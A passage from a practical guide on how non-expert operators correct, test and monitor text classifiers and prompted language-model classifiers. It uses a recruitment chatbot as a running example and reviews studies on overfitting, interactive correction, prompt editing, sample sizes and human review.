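An interface could show the operator a score that rises or falls with each edit. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested this with 25 people who had taken machine-learning courses or built models. Each participant worked on a classifier trained on 400 film reviews. They saw 56 of its most informative words or phrases, one at a time, with ten short examples of each, and decided whether the classifier should keep using it. The screen also showed the classifier's F1 with and without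 the word or phrase, measured on 100 other reviews. The researchers then measured the edited classifier's performance on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing.

| Average F1 | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews behind the score on the screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 separate reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The displayed score rose by four points, while performance on the separate reviews fell by one, which could be chance. With only 100 reviews, removing a word may raise the score because of a few unusual reviews, and these chance gains add up over 56 decisions. This is overfitting, which means adapting a classifier so closely to particular texts that the improvement does not carry over to others.

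People relied more on what a word meant than on the displayed score, but they still removed about half of the words. The outcomes varied widely, and the researchers found nothing that distinguished the people who improved their classifiers from those who made them worse.

They then simulated people using different strategies in 97,200 runs on film reviews, tweets and emails. On average, the edits had no reliable effect. They helped slightly with 500 labelled texts and did harm with 5,000. Fixing one misclassified text at a time did no worse than the other strategies, although the researchers had expected it to.

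This fits the results for EluciDebug, which started with only ten labelled messages. A person's knowledge of words can fill large gaps when a classifier has learned from very few texts, but the person is more likely to remove something useful when it has learned from thousands. Wu and colleagues conclude that labelling more texts may be a better use of people's time than choosing individual words.

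Participants in the experiment could only keep or remove words. They could not add phrases or see why the classifier had made a mistake. A recruiter who has already traced a group of errors to one cause is in a better position than they were. The results are still a good reason to distrust a rising score when it is measured on the same few questions that prompted the edits. EluciDebug does not guard against this problem, because it does not set aside separate messages for checking changes.

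### Safeguards for each edit

Undo is the simplest safeguard, and it would have let the recruiter recover immediately from strengthening "pay". But people undo an edit only if they notice that it did harm. After that edit, the bar for "pay" would look exactly as the recruiter wanted, while the evidence of harm would be in the list of questions.

Marking changed predictions draws attention to that list. The 2011 program gave changed emails a red background. AutoCoder placed a black dot beside each changed label, and the dot gradually faded if later edits didn't change the label again. These markers show which predictions changed, but not whether they improved. If the recruiter has checked the labels of some questions, the interface can divide the changes into corrections and new errors, with a separate group for unchecked questions.

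A preview gives the same information before the edit takes effect. EluciDebug has a limited version. When someone types a word they might add, it immediately shows how many messages contain it. A fuller preview would run the edited classifier on past questions. For the seven questions in which job-seekers or interns do the paying, all of which belong under Internships, it might look like this:

| Proposed change | Corrected | Newly wrong | Errors among the seven |
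|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 |
| Remove "intern" | Paying to apply | An intern paying for travel; an intern paying for insurance | 6 |
| Add "you pay" | An intern paying for housing each month | None | 4 |

The recruiter could see at once that removing "intern" does more harm than good here. The preview would also need ordinary Salary questions, because a change that moved every question to Internships would classify all seven of these correctly.

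Designers disagree about what to do when the operator insists on a doubtful edit. EluciDebug always applies it. Wu and colleagues suggest treating edits as uncertain evidence, so that a bad one has less effect on the classifier. This might protect accuracy, but it could also frustrate operators. A prototype that preceded the 2011 program did something similar, combining the person's setting for a word with the classifier's own, and people found it frustrating because the program didn't seem to follow their instructions. An interface could avoid both problems by showing the likely damage, asking for confirmation and then applying exactly what the operator chose.

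## Correcting neural and prompted classifiers

If a classifier adds up word weights, the recruiter can reduce the weight of "pay" by dragging a bar. A neural network has no single weight for "pay" to adjust. The recruiter can edit the prompt of a prompted classifier, but one new sentence can change the labels of unrelated questions. In both cases, the recruiter has to correct the classifier indirectly, then check what else changed.

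### Turning a corrected explanation into training examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe a loop they call explanatory interactive learning. The program picks a text the classifier is unsure about and shows the predicted label, along with the words that LIME considers most important. It runs LIME ten times and keeps the words that come up most often. The next step depends on what the user thinks of the result:

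- If the label and the words are both right, the user does nothing.
- If the label is wrong, the user gives the right one.
- If the label is right but some of the words should not matter, the user marks those words.

Suppose a neural network correctly puts "Can I apply for an internship in March?" under Internships, but the screen highlights "March", because many past questions about internships arrived just before a March deadline. The recruiter marks "March" as irrelevant. The program then copies the question, replacing "March" with "June" and "October", labels the copies Internships, and retrains the network with them, which makes "March" a less useful clue.

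Labels alone cannot always teach a classifier which words to rely on. If every Internships question in the training data contained both "internship" and "March", a network could rely on either word and still get every label right. Teso and Kersting tested their method on an existing set of tiny coloured images in which two different rules likewise always gave the same answer. Corrections steered one type of classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

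A larger test used photographs of clothing. Each training photograph had a small patch in one corner whose shade indicated the label, while in the test photographs the shade was random. A neural network trained on these photographs classified only 48% of the test photographs correctly. Adding one copy of each training photograph with a randomly shaded patch raised this to 82%, and adding more copies raised it to about 85%. This improvement required a correction for each of tens of thousands of photographs.

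A program that already knew the right answers supplied all of these corrections in place of a human user. The test on text used logistic regression rather than a neural network, and the corrections steadily improved the model's explanations. Teso and Kersting also questioned 17 students, who made no corrections and were asked only whether they trusted a classifier whose training they had watched.

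The method would also do little for "Do I have to pay to apply?". The network mislabels that question, so the program would ask only for the correct label. Marking "pay" as irrelevant would be a mistake anyway, because the word matters in questions about salary.

### Correcting whole topics

*Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification* (Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid, 2022) presents SemanticPush, a method designed to let people add missing evidence as well as remove irrelevant words. Before training begins, a program finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It then explains each label by topic, and users can make corrections by strengthening, weakening, removing or adding topics.

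In their worked example, the classifier labelled a news story about the sale of a gold-mining company, Forrest Gold, as "gold" when the right label was "acquisition". The explanation showed that the topic "Assets & Deposits" had pushed the classifier towards "gold". To teach the classifier about acquisitions, the user strengthens the topic "Merger & Acquisition", removes "Assets & Deposits" and adds "Key figures". The program then generates new training texts by drawing words at random from the corrected mix of topics. It also generates texts for "gold" from a different mix, so that the classifier learns to tell the two labels apart. The new texts are collections of words rather than proper sentences.

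Kiefer and colleagues tested SemanticPush on two collections of news stories, with 200 rounds of correction and ten new texts per round. It reached about 90% of its final F1 after 50 rounds. With a classifier built from decision trees, it clearly beat both ordinary labelling and Teso and Kersting's method. With a support vector machine, it was ahead early on but then stopped improving, partly because some of the corrections were wrong.

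These corrections also came from a program, which used a simple classifier to determine which topics mattered. That classifier had an F1 of only 0.71 to 0.74, which explains the wrong corrections. A real expert might make better corrections, or might tire long before the fiftieth round.

Kiefer and colleagues also measured how many of the words that should have mattered appeared in the classifier's explanations. For the decision trees, the share rose from 69.0% with labels alone to 71.1% with SemanticPush on one collection, and from 74.1% to 76.8% on the other. Teso and Kersting's method did no better than labels alone, which conflicts with their own result on text. One possible reason is that the method asks for word corrections only when the label is right, and a program that selects uncertain texts may rarely find such cases.

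A recruiter could not set up SemanticPush without help. Someone has to choose the number of topics, which was 13 for one collection and 100 for the other, and check that the topics make sense.

### Switching off parts of the network

FIND (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people correct the network itself. The researchers used small neural networks with 30 internal features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, FIND draws a word cloud of these phrases, with larger type for a stronger response. People say which label the cloud fits, if any. If most of them disagree with how the network uses the feature, FIND switches the feature off and retrains the last step of the network without it.

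In a test of this method with people, ten crowdworkers judged each word cloud, and their votes decided which features to switch off. One network learned to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using the same collection in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found the misleading word "Posting". Many of the network's phrases for atheism contained the names of people who had written posts, such as Keith and Schneider. The votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The correction would have looked harmful to an operator who tested only on posts from the same collection, where F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere.

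The results for bias were mixed. A network that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses often mislabelled female surgeons and male nurses. After the crowdworkers' corrections, a measure of inequality between men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for surgeons mislabelled as nurses, and from 0.338 to 0.149 for nurses mislabelled as surgeons. But the corrections made the bias worse in a network that detected abuse and tended to treat any mention of women as abusive.

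Some features combined a good reason for a classification with a bad one. A feature that responds to "these girls are terrible" detects both an insult and a reference to women, and the crowdworkers usually kept such features because they fitted the label "abusive". When one person switched off all the features with a gendered word, which were 18 of the 30, bias mostly fell, but F1 on the original texts also fell by 4%. A recruiter would face the same choice about whether to keep a feature that responds to both "you pay" and "I pay".

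Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also point out that the standard version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 768 such features. Few operators would look through 768 word clouds, and current models are much larger.

| Method | What people correct | Who made the corrections in the tests | Classifier tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory interactive learning | Words that should not matter | A program | Logistic regression |
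| SemanticPush | Topics | A program | Decision trees and a support vector machine |
| FIND | Internal features | Crowdworkers, and one person with a stricter rule | Small neural networks |

Only FIND has evidence from people correcting a neural text classifier, and its crowdworkers judged word clouds rather than running a classifier. For a recruiter, the most practical idea is probably contrasting examples, which need no special program. The recruiter could write ten questions in which an intern pays for something and ten in which the company pays an intern, worded as similarly as possible, and have the network retrained on them.

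### Why editing a prompt can change unrelated labels

In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked language models to label news reports by what one political actor had done to another. The prompt contained a codebook, a list of labels with a definition and rules for each. In a test on 312 examples, reversing the order of the entries without rewording them changed 21.2% of the assigned labels.

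Rewording can have the same effect. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether an AI agent had broken a safety policy by republishing copyrighted health information. It returned "safe" all three times under the original policy, and "safe" again after the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice. It returned "unsafe" under two other rewordings with the same meaning.

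When an operator edits a criterion in a prompt, both the prompt's meaning and its wording change, and either could cause a label to change. To tell which, the operator can word the new criterion in two ways and compare the labels. Labels that change under only one version probably depend on the wording.

*Case as Judge* avoids the problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. Its system stores past cases with their labels, and each case similar enough to a new post counts as one vote on that post's label. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the affected cases. The correction changes results only for posts that resemble those cases, but someone has to find every affected case.

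### How Promptimizer suggests edits

Wang and colleagues designed Promptimizer for the point at which people's own prompts stop improving, often after about five minutes. It works in six steps:

1. The user describes the comments to catch, or pastes in an example, and a language model drafts a fuller description.
2. The program runs the draft five times on a set of comments and asks the user to label 20, starting with those where the five answers disagree. These are the comments most likely to reveal something the description leaves unclear.
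3. Using the labels, the program adds criteria for what to catch and what not to catch. The finished prompt also contains four examples. The researchers kept the number low so that people could still read the whole prompt.
4. As the user marks mistakes, a language model suggests a reason for each one. The program groups similar reasons and summarises each group as a "failure pattern".
5. The user picks a pattern, or a single mistake. For a single mistake, the user can choose and edit a suggested reason, so that the program does not have to guess what was wrong.
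6. The program proposes new versions of the prompt. It can make only four kinds of edit, which are to add or change a criterion for what to catch, or to add or change one for what not to catch. Next to each version, it shows how many mistakes the edit would fix and how many it would introduce. The user chooses one.

The reasons suggested in step 4 may not be the real causes of the mistakes. This matters less here than it would in an explanation, because the program tests every edit on labelled comments before the user chooses one. But the counts in step 6 often come from the same comments that prompted the edit, so the chosen edit may overfit those comments.

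### Promptimizer compared with automatic editing

Wang and colleagues compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, to test whether the user's involvement helped. The 16 participants were students who imagined managing comments on a YouTube channel. Each chose a topic, either political hate speech or experiences of food and culture, and labelled 200 comments. They then improved a filter with three rounds of Promptimizer edits, while ProTeGi made three rounds of edits to the same starting filter. The test used 100 of each person's labelled comments.

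| Average over 16 people | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting filter | 0.711 | 0.507 | 0.570 | 0.710 |
| After three Promptimizer rounds | 0.717 | 0.599 | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| After three automatic rounds | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.630 | 0.749 |

In the paper, the headings of the last two columns are the other way round, probably by mistake. An average F1 cannot be higher than the harmonic mean of the average precision and recall, which is 0.65 after the Promptimizer rounds, so the 0.756 listed as F1 must be a different measure. Either way, three rounds of editing improved the filters, mostly by raising recall, and it made no real difference whether a person took part.

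All 16 participants nevertheless preferred Promptimizer for improving their filters. They found its edits easier to understand and thought they worked better, which the test did not confirm. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, and that 100 comments were too few to show the improvement. They also accept that people may have overrated the result because of the effort they had put in, as participants found the editing fairly demanding.

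Some participants chose to fix single mistakes because they could predict the edit's effect. Others preferred to work on patterns of failure, since fixing one comment might not help with any others. One participant had no preference and took the first mistake on the list. Another realised while editing that some of the original labels were wrong and changed them, whereas an automatic program would have kept optimising for the old ones.

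### Three weeks with YouTube creators

The ten creators who made 41 filters used Promptimizer through a website called Puffin, which fetched new comments from their channels every hour. They had to review the comments the filters caught every other day and edit the filters at least three times a week. Each creator spent about three hours in total on the study.

The creators rated the tool highly for creating and improving filters, but the study did not measure the filters' accuracy or compare them with anything else. Labelling was useful even before it improved a filter. One creator thought he knew what he wanted to catch, but found while labelling the 20 comments that his preferences were not very clear.

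The creators could change only the wording of their filters. This could not fix mistakes caused by missing information, because the filters, like those in the 37-person experiment, received only the comment. For example, one creator's filter for personal attacks caught two viewers insulting each other because it could not distinguish those insults from ones aimed at her.

How much control people wanted depended on what the filter did. One creator wanted an easy tool for collecting interesting comments, but would want to be "pretty precise" about any filter that removed comments. Running the filters on a late-2023 version of GPT-4 cost $20 to $30 per creator per week. This probably costs less now, but testing each proposed edit on every labelled comment will always cost more than running a filter.

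### Writing rules from errors automatically

A program can also write readable rules without consulting anyone. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents ERGO, which starts with a prompt that only lists the labels. ERGO classifies 20 labelled texts, then shows a language model which ones it got right and wrong. The model has to work out which labels are being confused, write rules to separate them, and rewrite the prompt. Without the correctly classified texts, the model tends to write rules that are too broad and make correct classifications wrong. ERGO repeats this with new texts and keeps the prompt that does best on a separate set.

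Some of ERGO's rules capture conventions that nobody could guess from the labels. In one collection, questions about companies belong under "human beings". After one mistake about a Japanese electronics company, ERGO added a rule that organisations count as human beings, which corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions. In Larson and colleagues' collection of requests to an assistant, it learned to separate requests to set or change something from requests to look something up. That rule distinguished several pairs of easily confused labels, including those for creating a reminder and checking one.

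Across eight collections, ERGO's rules averaged 85.6% accuracy, the same as an unoptimised prompt with 20 varied examples.

| Collection | 20 varied examples | ERGO |
|---|---|---|
| Types of question (6 labels) | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Requests to an assistant (150 labels) | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Hate speech (2 labels) | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Online discussion topics (20 labels) | 70.8% | 66.8% |

ERGO did well when many errors involved the same distinction, and badly when they were spread over many overlapping labels. Its rules could also be too rigid: a rule that swearing is not in itself hate speech led it to miss some gendered slurs. Cui and colleagues advise starting with varied examples, reading the errors, and writing rules only if the same distinction keeps coming up, as it does in the recruiter's five errors about who is paying.

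A rule that ERGO writes can only be as good as the labels. Cui and colleagues found 162 test texts on which three different methods always gave the same "wrong" answer. When they read these texts, they found that most were mislabeled. ERGO was not tested with operators, so we don't know whether they would notice a bad rule before accepting it.

### Whether the model follows a rule people can read

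An operator can read a prompt to see what the model should do. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model does it by giving each label the definition of a different one. For example, the label "rally" might come with the definition of a march, so a model that follows the definitions should label marches as rallies. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small language model.

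| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

The model seldom followed the definitions when they were swapped to conflict with the label names. Further training on correctly labelled texts made it more accurate under the normal definitions, but in most cases no more likely to follow the swapped ones. So an accurate classifier may be using the usual meanings of the label names instead of its written rules.

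Examples had more influence. When the researchers changed the labels on the examples in the prompt, the model's answers shifted towards the new labels. The model followed the swapped definitions much more often when the examples agreed with them. A recruiter who changes the definition of Salary should also check every example in the prompt, because one old example that puts "Do I pay rent every month?" under Salary could work against the new definition.

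These tests are harsher than ordinary editing. Few operators would call a march a rally, and Mishra and colleagues did not test small changes to what a label covers. More detailed rules clearly helped in He, Brandt and colleagues' experiment, where average F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Both experiments used fairly small models. The best current models probably follow definitions more closely, but the operator cannot tell how closely by reading the prompt.

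*Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes two tests that the recruiter could run in a few minutes:

- **An absurd exception.** The recruiter adds the rule "If the question contains the word 'elephant', never choose Salary" and puts the word into a few questions about pay. The label should change only when both the rule and the word are present. If the model ignores such a plain exception, it may ignore subtler ones too.
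- **A meaningless name.** The recruiter renames Salary "Label 1" throughout the prompt but keeps its definition. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was relying on the name. The small models in the paper did worse under this test.

### Editing one criterion for Salary

Before changing a criterion, the recruiter should check that it is causing the errors. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives one example where the definition was the cause and one where it was not, both from the reports of violence in Pakistan. The definition of "Other" mostly described what did not belong there, so the model put many reports that belonged there under more specific labels. The errors with another label arose because people had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, and no rewording of the definition could match both.

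Suppose the recruiter's chatbot now uses a prompted classifier that puts "Do I have to pay to apply?" under Salary. The recruiters agree that the question belongs under Internships, so the labels are consistent and the criterion needs to change.

| | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Before | Salary covers questions about pay, including what interns earn. |
| After | Salary covers questions about money that the company pays to employees or interns. If the job-seeker or intern is the one paying, choose Internships. |

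The new version gives the label to choose instead of the one to avoid, because language models sometimes mishandle "not". The recruiter then needs to recheck other questions as well as the one that prompted the edit.

| Question to recheck | Right label | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Do I have to pay to apply? | Internships | It prompted the edit. |
| Is there a fee for the training? | Internships | It has the same meaning without the word "pay". |
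| How much do you pay an intern per month? | Salary | It was right before and should stay right. |
| Do interns get travel money? | The recruiters must decide | The old criterion left it open, and the new one points to Salary. |
| Will I pay tax on my wages? | Salary | The new rule could wrongly move it to Internships. |
| Can I apply as an intern? | Internships | It has nothing to do with the edit, so a change would be a side effect. |

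Judging a criterion and the test questions at the same time can be tiring. In a study of *iRULER* (2026), a tool for writing the criteria a language model uses to mark essays, people felt more involved when they wrote their own criteria. But one participant said that thinking about the quality of the criteria and the essay at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two". It is easier to write down the correct labels for the test questions first and then edit the criterion.

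The new criterion is sensible, but it fails on the question about tax. The employee pays the tax, so a model that follows the criterion to the letter will choose Internships. The recruiter could add an exception for tax, but might do better to replace the second sentence with "Questions about fees or costs of applying, training, travel or housing belong under Internships." That would keep the question about tax under Salary. But it would again be unclear where the question about travel money belongs, because it mentions travel but asks what the company pays.

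## Testing changes and running the classifier after launch

The recruiter has rewritten the criterion for Salary so that questions about the costs of applying, training, travel or housing go to Internships. The new wording works on the few questions the recruiter had in mind while writing it. Job-seekers will ask thousands of other questions, and the edit may have made the labels for some of those worse.

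### Comparing the old version with the new one

The recruiter can test the edit in five steps:

1. **Hold back some questions.** Before editing, the recruiter picks past questions at random and puts them away, so that they can't influence the new wording.
2. **Run both versions.** The old and new classifiers label the same held-back questions.
3. **Read the flips.** These are the questions whose label changed. The screen should hide which version chose which label, because people who have just written a criterion want it to have worked.
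4. **Decide.** The recruiter weighs the corrections against the new errors. One new wrong answer about pay may matter more than three corrected ones about housing.
5. **Keep a way back.** The recruiter saves the old version and can restore it if complaints start coming in.

Suppose the two versions classify 14 of 300 held-back questions differently. Nine of these flips are corrections, three are new errors, and two are about travel money, which the recruiters still can't agree on. Reading the 14 takes a few minutes, and nobody has to label the other 286 for this comparison because both versions classify them the same way. The recruiter could therefore run both versions on 3,000 unlabelled questions and read only the 140 or so that flip. But the flips don't include mistakes that both versions make, so the recruiter still needs a labelled sample to measure the chatbot's overall accuracy.

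Some flips may have nothing to do with the edit. As *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* points out, a language model doesn't always give the same text the same label. The recruiter can measure this by running the old prompt twice. If five of the 300 labels change between the runs, perhaps five of the 14 flips were also due to chance.

### How little a small sample proves

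If a classifier labels 70 out of 100 random questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%. This is a 95% interval, which means about 95 in every 100 ranges calculated this way contain the true figure. The margin is roughly 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or nine points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Small improvements are even harder to detect. Suppose the old version is right 70% of the time and the new one 75%, and each labels its own random sample. The number of questions needed for each version is

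n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Few recruiters will label 2,500 questions to test one sentence.

The calculation assumes the two samples are independent. Testing both versions on the same questions takes far fewer questions, because differences between the samples can no longer hide the effect of the edit. If the new version corrects 7% of the labels and makes 2% wrong that were right before, about 280 questions are enough.

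The recruiter's edit corrected nine errors and introduced three, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A fair coin tossed 12 times splits at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. The recruiter could look among unlabelled questions for more classifications that the edit changes, or accept the edit because the criterion makes sense and the edit is easy to undo.

### Why the same test questions wear out

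Suppose the recruiter tries 20 wordings of the criterion on the same 100 questions and keeps the one with the best score. If all 20 are really 70% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, the best will score about 78% or 79% by luck. Real wordings share many of their mistakes, so the best score is usually less inflated than this, but the inflation grows with every attempt. This is the overfitting that misled the people in Wu, Weld and Heer's experiment.

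A simple remedy is to keep two sets of questions, a practice set and a sealed set. The recruiter can consult the practice set freely while editing the prompt, but opens the sealed set only when a version seems ready. Once the recruiter has read the errors in the sealed set and edited the prompt to fix them, those questions belong in the practice set, and new questions that users send the chatbot each day can replace them.

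Even a sealed test set contains only past texts. Andersen, in *Why Do We Need Domain-Experts for End-to-End Text Classification?*, notes that accuracy on held-back texts typically overestimates accuracy in real use, and that the texts people send tend to change over time. It is therefore best to test the classifier on the newest texts.

### Choosing which decisions to check

Checking a random sample of decisions gives a fair estimate of a classifier's accuracy but finds mistakes slowly. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, 20 random decisions will contain about one error. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) looked for ways to find more errors with fewer checks. They studied classifiers that only the user can judge, such as one that files a person's email, and assumed that most people would check very few decisions, perhaps fewer than ten.

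They proposed three ways for a program to rank texts for checking. It can start with those where the classifier's confidence is lowest, those least like the training texts, or those containing the fewest of the 20 words most useful for telling the labels apart.

In automated trials on news stories, emails and online discussions, all three methods found more errors than random checking. The lowest-confidence ranking usually did best. For one classifier that was wrong only 3.5% of the time, 63% of the texts this ranking selected were errors. People working by themselves might check typical examples of each label, or texts full of important words. These two approaches generally did no better than random checking and sometimes did worse, because even poor classifiers tend to get such texts right.

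Groce and colleagues then tested the rankings on 48 people, none of them computer science students. Each person had ten minutes per ranking to find errors among 200 messages, about 30 of which had the wrong label.

| Messages the program suggested first | Average errors found | Helpfulness out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Least like the training texts | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Fewest useful words | 10.0 | 4.6 |
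| No suggestions | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The three versions with suggestions were also the only ones that marked messages automatically. When someone marked a message right or wrong, these versions gave the same mark to similar messages with the same label. People made about 55 marks in ten minutes, and together with the automatic ones these covered 117 of the 200 messages. The automatic "right" marks were correct 92% of the time, but marking every message "right" would have been correct about 85% of the time. The automatic "wrong" marks were correct only 19% of the time. An interface should show automatic marks in a different style, as this one did, and should not count them as checks by a person.

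Ranking by confidence also puts confident mistakes last, so people can miss them. One message asked about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently filed it under computers. Of the people who had this message in their set, 19 of 23 found the error when the program suggested messages with few useful words first, compared with 9 of 24 when it ranked by confidence. In the automated trials, ranking messages by how much they differed from the training texts was usually the better way to find confident mistakes.

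A sensible weekly check for the recruiter might include ten low-confidence questions, ten unusual ones and ten random ones. Only the random ones give a usable estimate of overall accuracy. Groce and colleagues' best classifier would have seemed wrong most of the time if someone had measured its accuracy on the low-confidence questions alone.

### Tests for particular abilities

Past questions may not cover a case the recruiter cares about. For example, only a few job-seekers have asked about fees. The recruiter can write tests for such cases using CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. CheckList has three kinds of test, and the recruiter could write all of them without code.

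| Kind of test | The recruiter's example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases of one ability | "Is there a fee for the training?" | Internships |
| A change that shouldn't matter | Add "Hi there" or a spelling mistake to "What do interns earn?" | The label stays Salary |
| A change with a known effect | Turn "Do you pay for housing?" into "How much do you pay per month?" | The label moves to Salary |

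One template produces many tests. Filling the blank in "Do I have to pay for ___?" with six endings, such as "training" and "insurance", gives six questions, and using three different openings for the sentence brings the total to 18. If the chatbot fails 12 of the 18, the recruiter knows which ability is weak. An overall accuracy of 90% would not show this.

Passing all 18 tests doesn't mean the chatbot will handle real questions about fees, since job-seekers use words the recruiter didn't think of. The recruiter can also overfit a prompt to these tests by copying their wording into the criterion. Changing the endings from time to time makes that less likely. The tests are most useful as a quick check after every edit, before the slower work of reading flips.

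### Recruiters, developers and the manager between them

The fullest account of operators maintaining a text classifier at work is in two short 2019 papers from jobpal, a Berlin company that built recruitment chatbots. All three researchers worked for jobpal, so the papers are not independent evaluations.

A chatbot usually started with 50 to 70 topics and grew to between 100 and 200 as job-seekers asked unexpected questions. Two to four recruiters were responsible for it and its 1,000 to 12,000 example questions. Traffic was often light. In the two projects that Kuksenok and Praß describe, about 250 people asked questions over three months at one company, and about 15 people a week did at the other.

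When a chatbot gave a bad answer, it was hard to tell who should fix it. The cause could be a software bug, poor example questions, a misunderstanding about what a topic meant, or the design of the conversation. Developers had the analysis scripts but didn't know what applicants needed to hear. Recruiters did know, but they couldn't run the scripts, so the project manager ran them and also had to turn the recruiters' complaints into tasks for the developers.

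The arrangement worked well during chatbot design, but Kuksenok and Praß considered it a long-term weakness because so much depended on one person. They wanted to move the analysis into the recruiters' own interface, but did not report on a finished version.

### Treating rare topics as questions to decline

The analysis that project managers used most came to include a measure called nex-cv. Kuksenok and Martyniv designed it because ordinary accuracy figures made the chatbots seem better than they felt to use. Nex-cv is a variant of cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on most of the examples and tests it on the rest.

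In ordinary cross-validation, every test question belongs to a topic the classifier has learned, so the test can't show whether the chatbot declines questions that no topic covers. Kuksenok and Martyniv used rare topics to stand in for such questions:

1. The program marks topics as rare, starting with the smallest, until they contain 15% of all the example questions.
2. It takes a fifth of the questions from each common topic for the test and leaves the rest for training.
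3. It removes a fifth of the rare topics from the training data entirely. Their questions go into the test, where the correct response is to decline.
4. It trains the classifier, runs the test and records which topics the classifier confused. It then repeats the process with other random splits.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 example questions belong to 50 rare topics, with three questions in each. The test contains 170 questions from common topics and 30 from ten rare topics that the classifier has never seen. If the classifier labels the 170 perfectly but also answers the other 30, it scores only 85%.

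The method assumes that future unfamiliar questions will resemble the current rare ones. Kuksenok and Martyniv mention an exception, which arose when something broke elsewhere on a company's website and people used the chatbot to report it. Those questions had little to do with recruitment.

They found that staff best understood the results and acted on them when told which two or three topics were causing the most trouble, and that staff didn't need the score itself. The project manager ranked pairs of topics by how often the classifier confused them, reviewed the worst two or three pairs with the recruiters, and ran the test again. Most of the problems were overlaps between related topics, which a recruiter can understand without knowing how the classifier works.

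In one project, the share of questions that the chatbot answered without passing them to a person, called the automation rate, had fallen as low as 40%. The recruiters were frustrated to keep seeing questions that people had asked before. The chatbot had about 200 topics but only about 1,000 examples, an average of five per topic, and many topics had fewer. A project manager cleaned up the examples and explained each change to the recruiters in calls and emails. The automation rate rose into the 70s and stayed there, even as the number of examples grew by a quarter.

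This is a striking improvement, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from nex-cv. The project was one of the first on which the team developed the measure, there was no comparison project, and jobpal redesigned the recruiters' interface in the following months. The project manager made the repairs, so the case doesn't show that recruiters could have made them alone. The automation rate also counts every answer, right or wrong, so a chatbot that answered every question would reach 100%.

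Quality-control staff at jobpal read questions and answers from six struggling chatbots and judged whether each answer seemed reasonable. Their ratings were higher than the automatic nex-cv scores for all six chatbots, and much higher for four. In those four, recruiters had created overlapping topics, so a question sent to the "wrong" topic often got an acceptable answer. If the recruiter's question bank has separate topics for internship pay and internship benefits, for example, merging them may help more than any change to the classifier.

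### Approving answers without reading them

By 2019, jobpal's chatbots were answering about 70% of questions without passing them to recruiters. According to Kuksenok and Praß, recruiters approved about 60% of those answers and corrected the rest. Out of every 100 questions, recruiters therefore approved the chatbot's answers to about 42, corrected its answers to about 28 and received the other 30. Kuksenok and Martyniv give the approval rate as about two-thirds, which would raise the 42 to about 47. Either way, recruiters approved the chatbot's answers to fewer than half of all questions, which the 70% automation rate doesn't show.

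Even the count of 42 right answers may be too high. Kuksenok and Praß worried that much of the review was passive, with recruiters just agreeing with the chatbot's suggestions, but they had no measurements of how carefully people read. If recruiters corrected 28 wrong answers but overlooked a quarter of all the wrong ones, about 37 of the 70 automatic answers would have been wrong and only about 33 right.

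Careless approval can also make the classifier worse. The chatbots learned from earlier questions and answers, so an approved mistake becomes a training example for the next version. The approval rate then rises even though the answers haven't improved.

Hiding the chatbot's label from recruiters would force them to think, but it would also waste their time. Andersen cites research in which people labelled texts faster and more accurately when they could see a classifier's suggestion. A compromise is to hide the label on a small random share of questions, perhaps one in 20, and ask the recruiter to choose first. If recruiters agree with the chatbot on 90% of the labels they can see but only 70% of the hidden ones, they are probably approving many labels without much thought. An interface could also show a few labels known to be wrong and count how many the recruiters approve, provided they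 have agreed to this and nobody uses the results to judge their performance.

### Deciding which questions to hand over

The chatbot hands over questions when the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold. To choose that threshold, the recruiter needs to see how the chatbot would have handled past questions at each setting. The interface might show this for a day with 200 questions, 20 of which the classifier gets wrong.

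| Threshold | Answered automatically | Wrong answers sent | Passed to a recruiter | Passed on and would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 190 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 175 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
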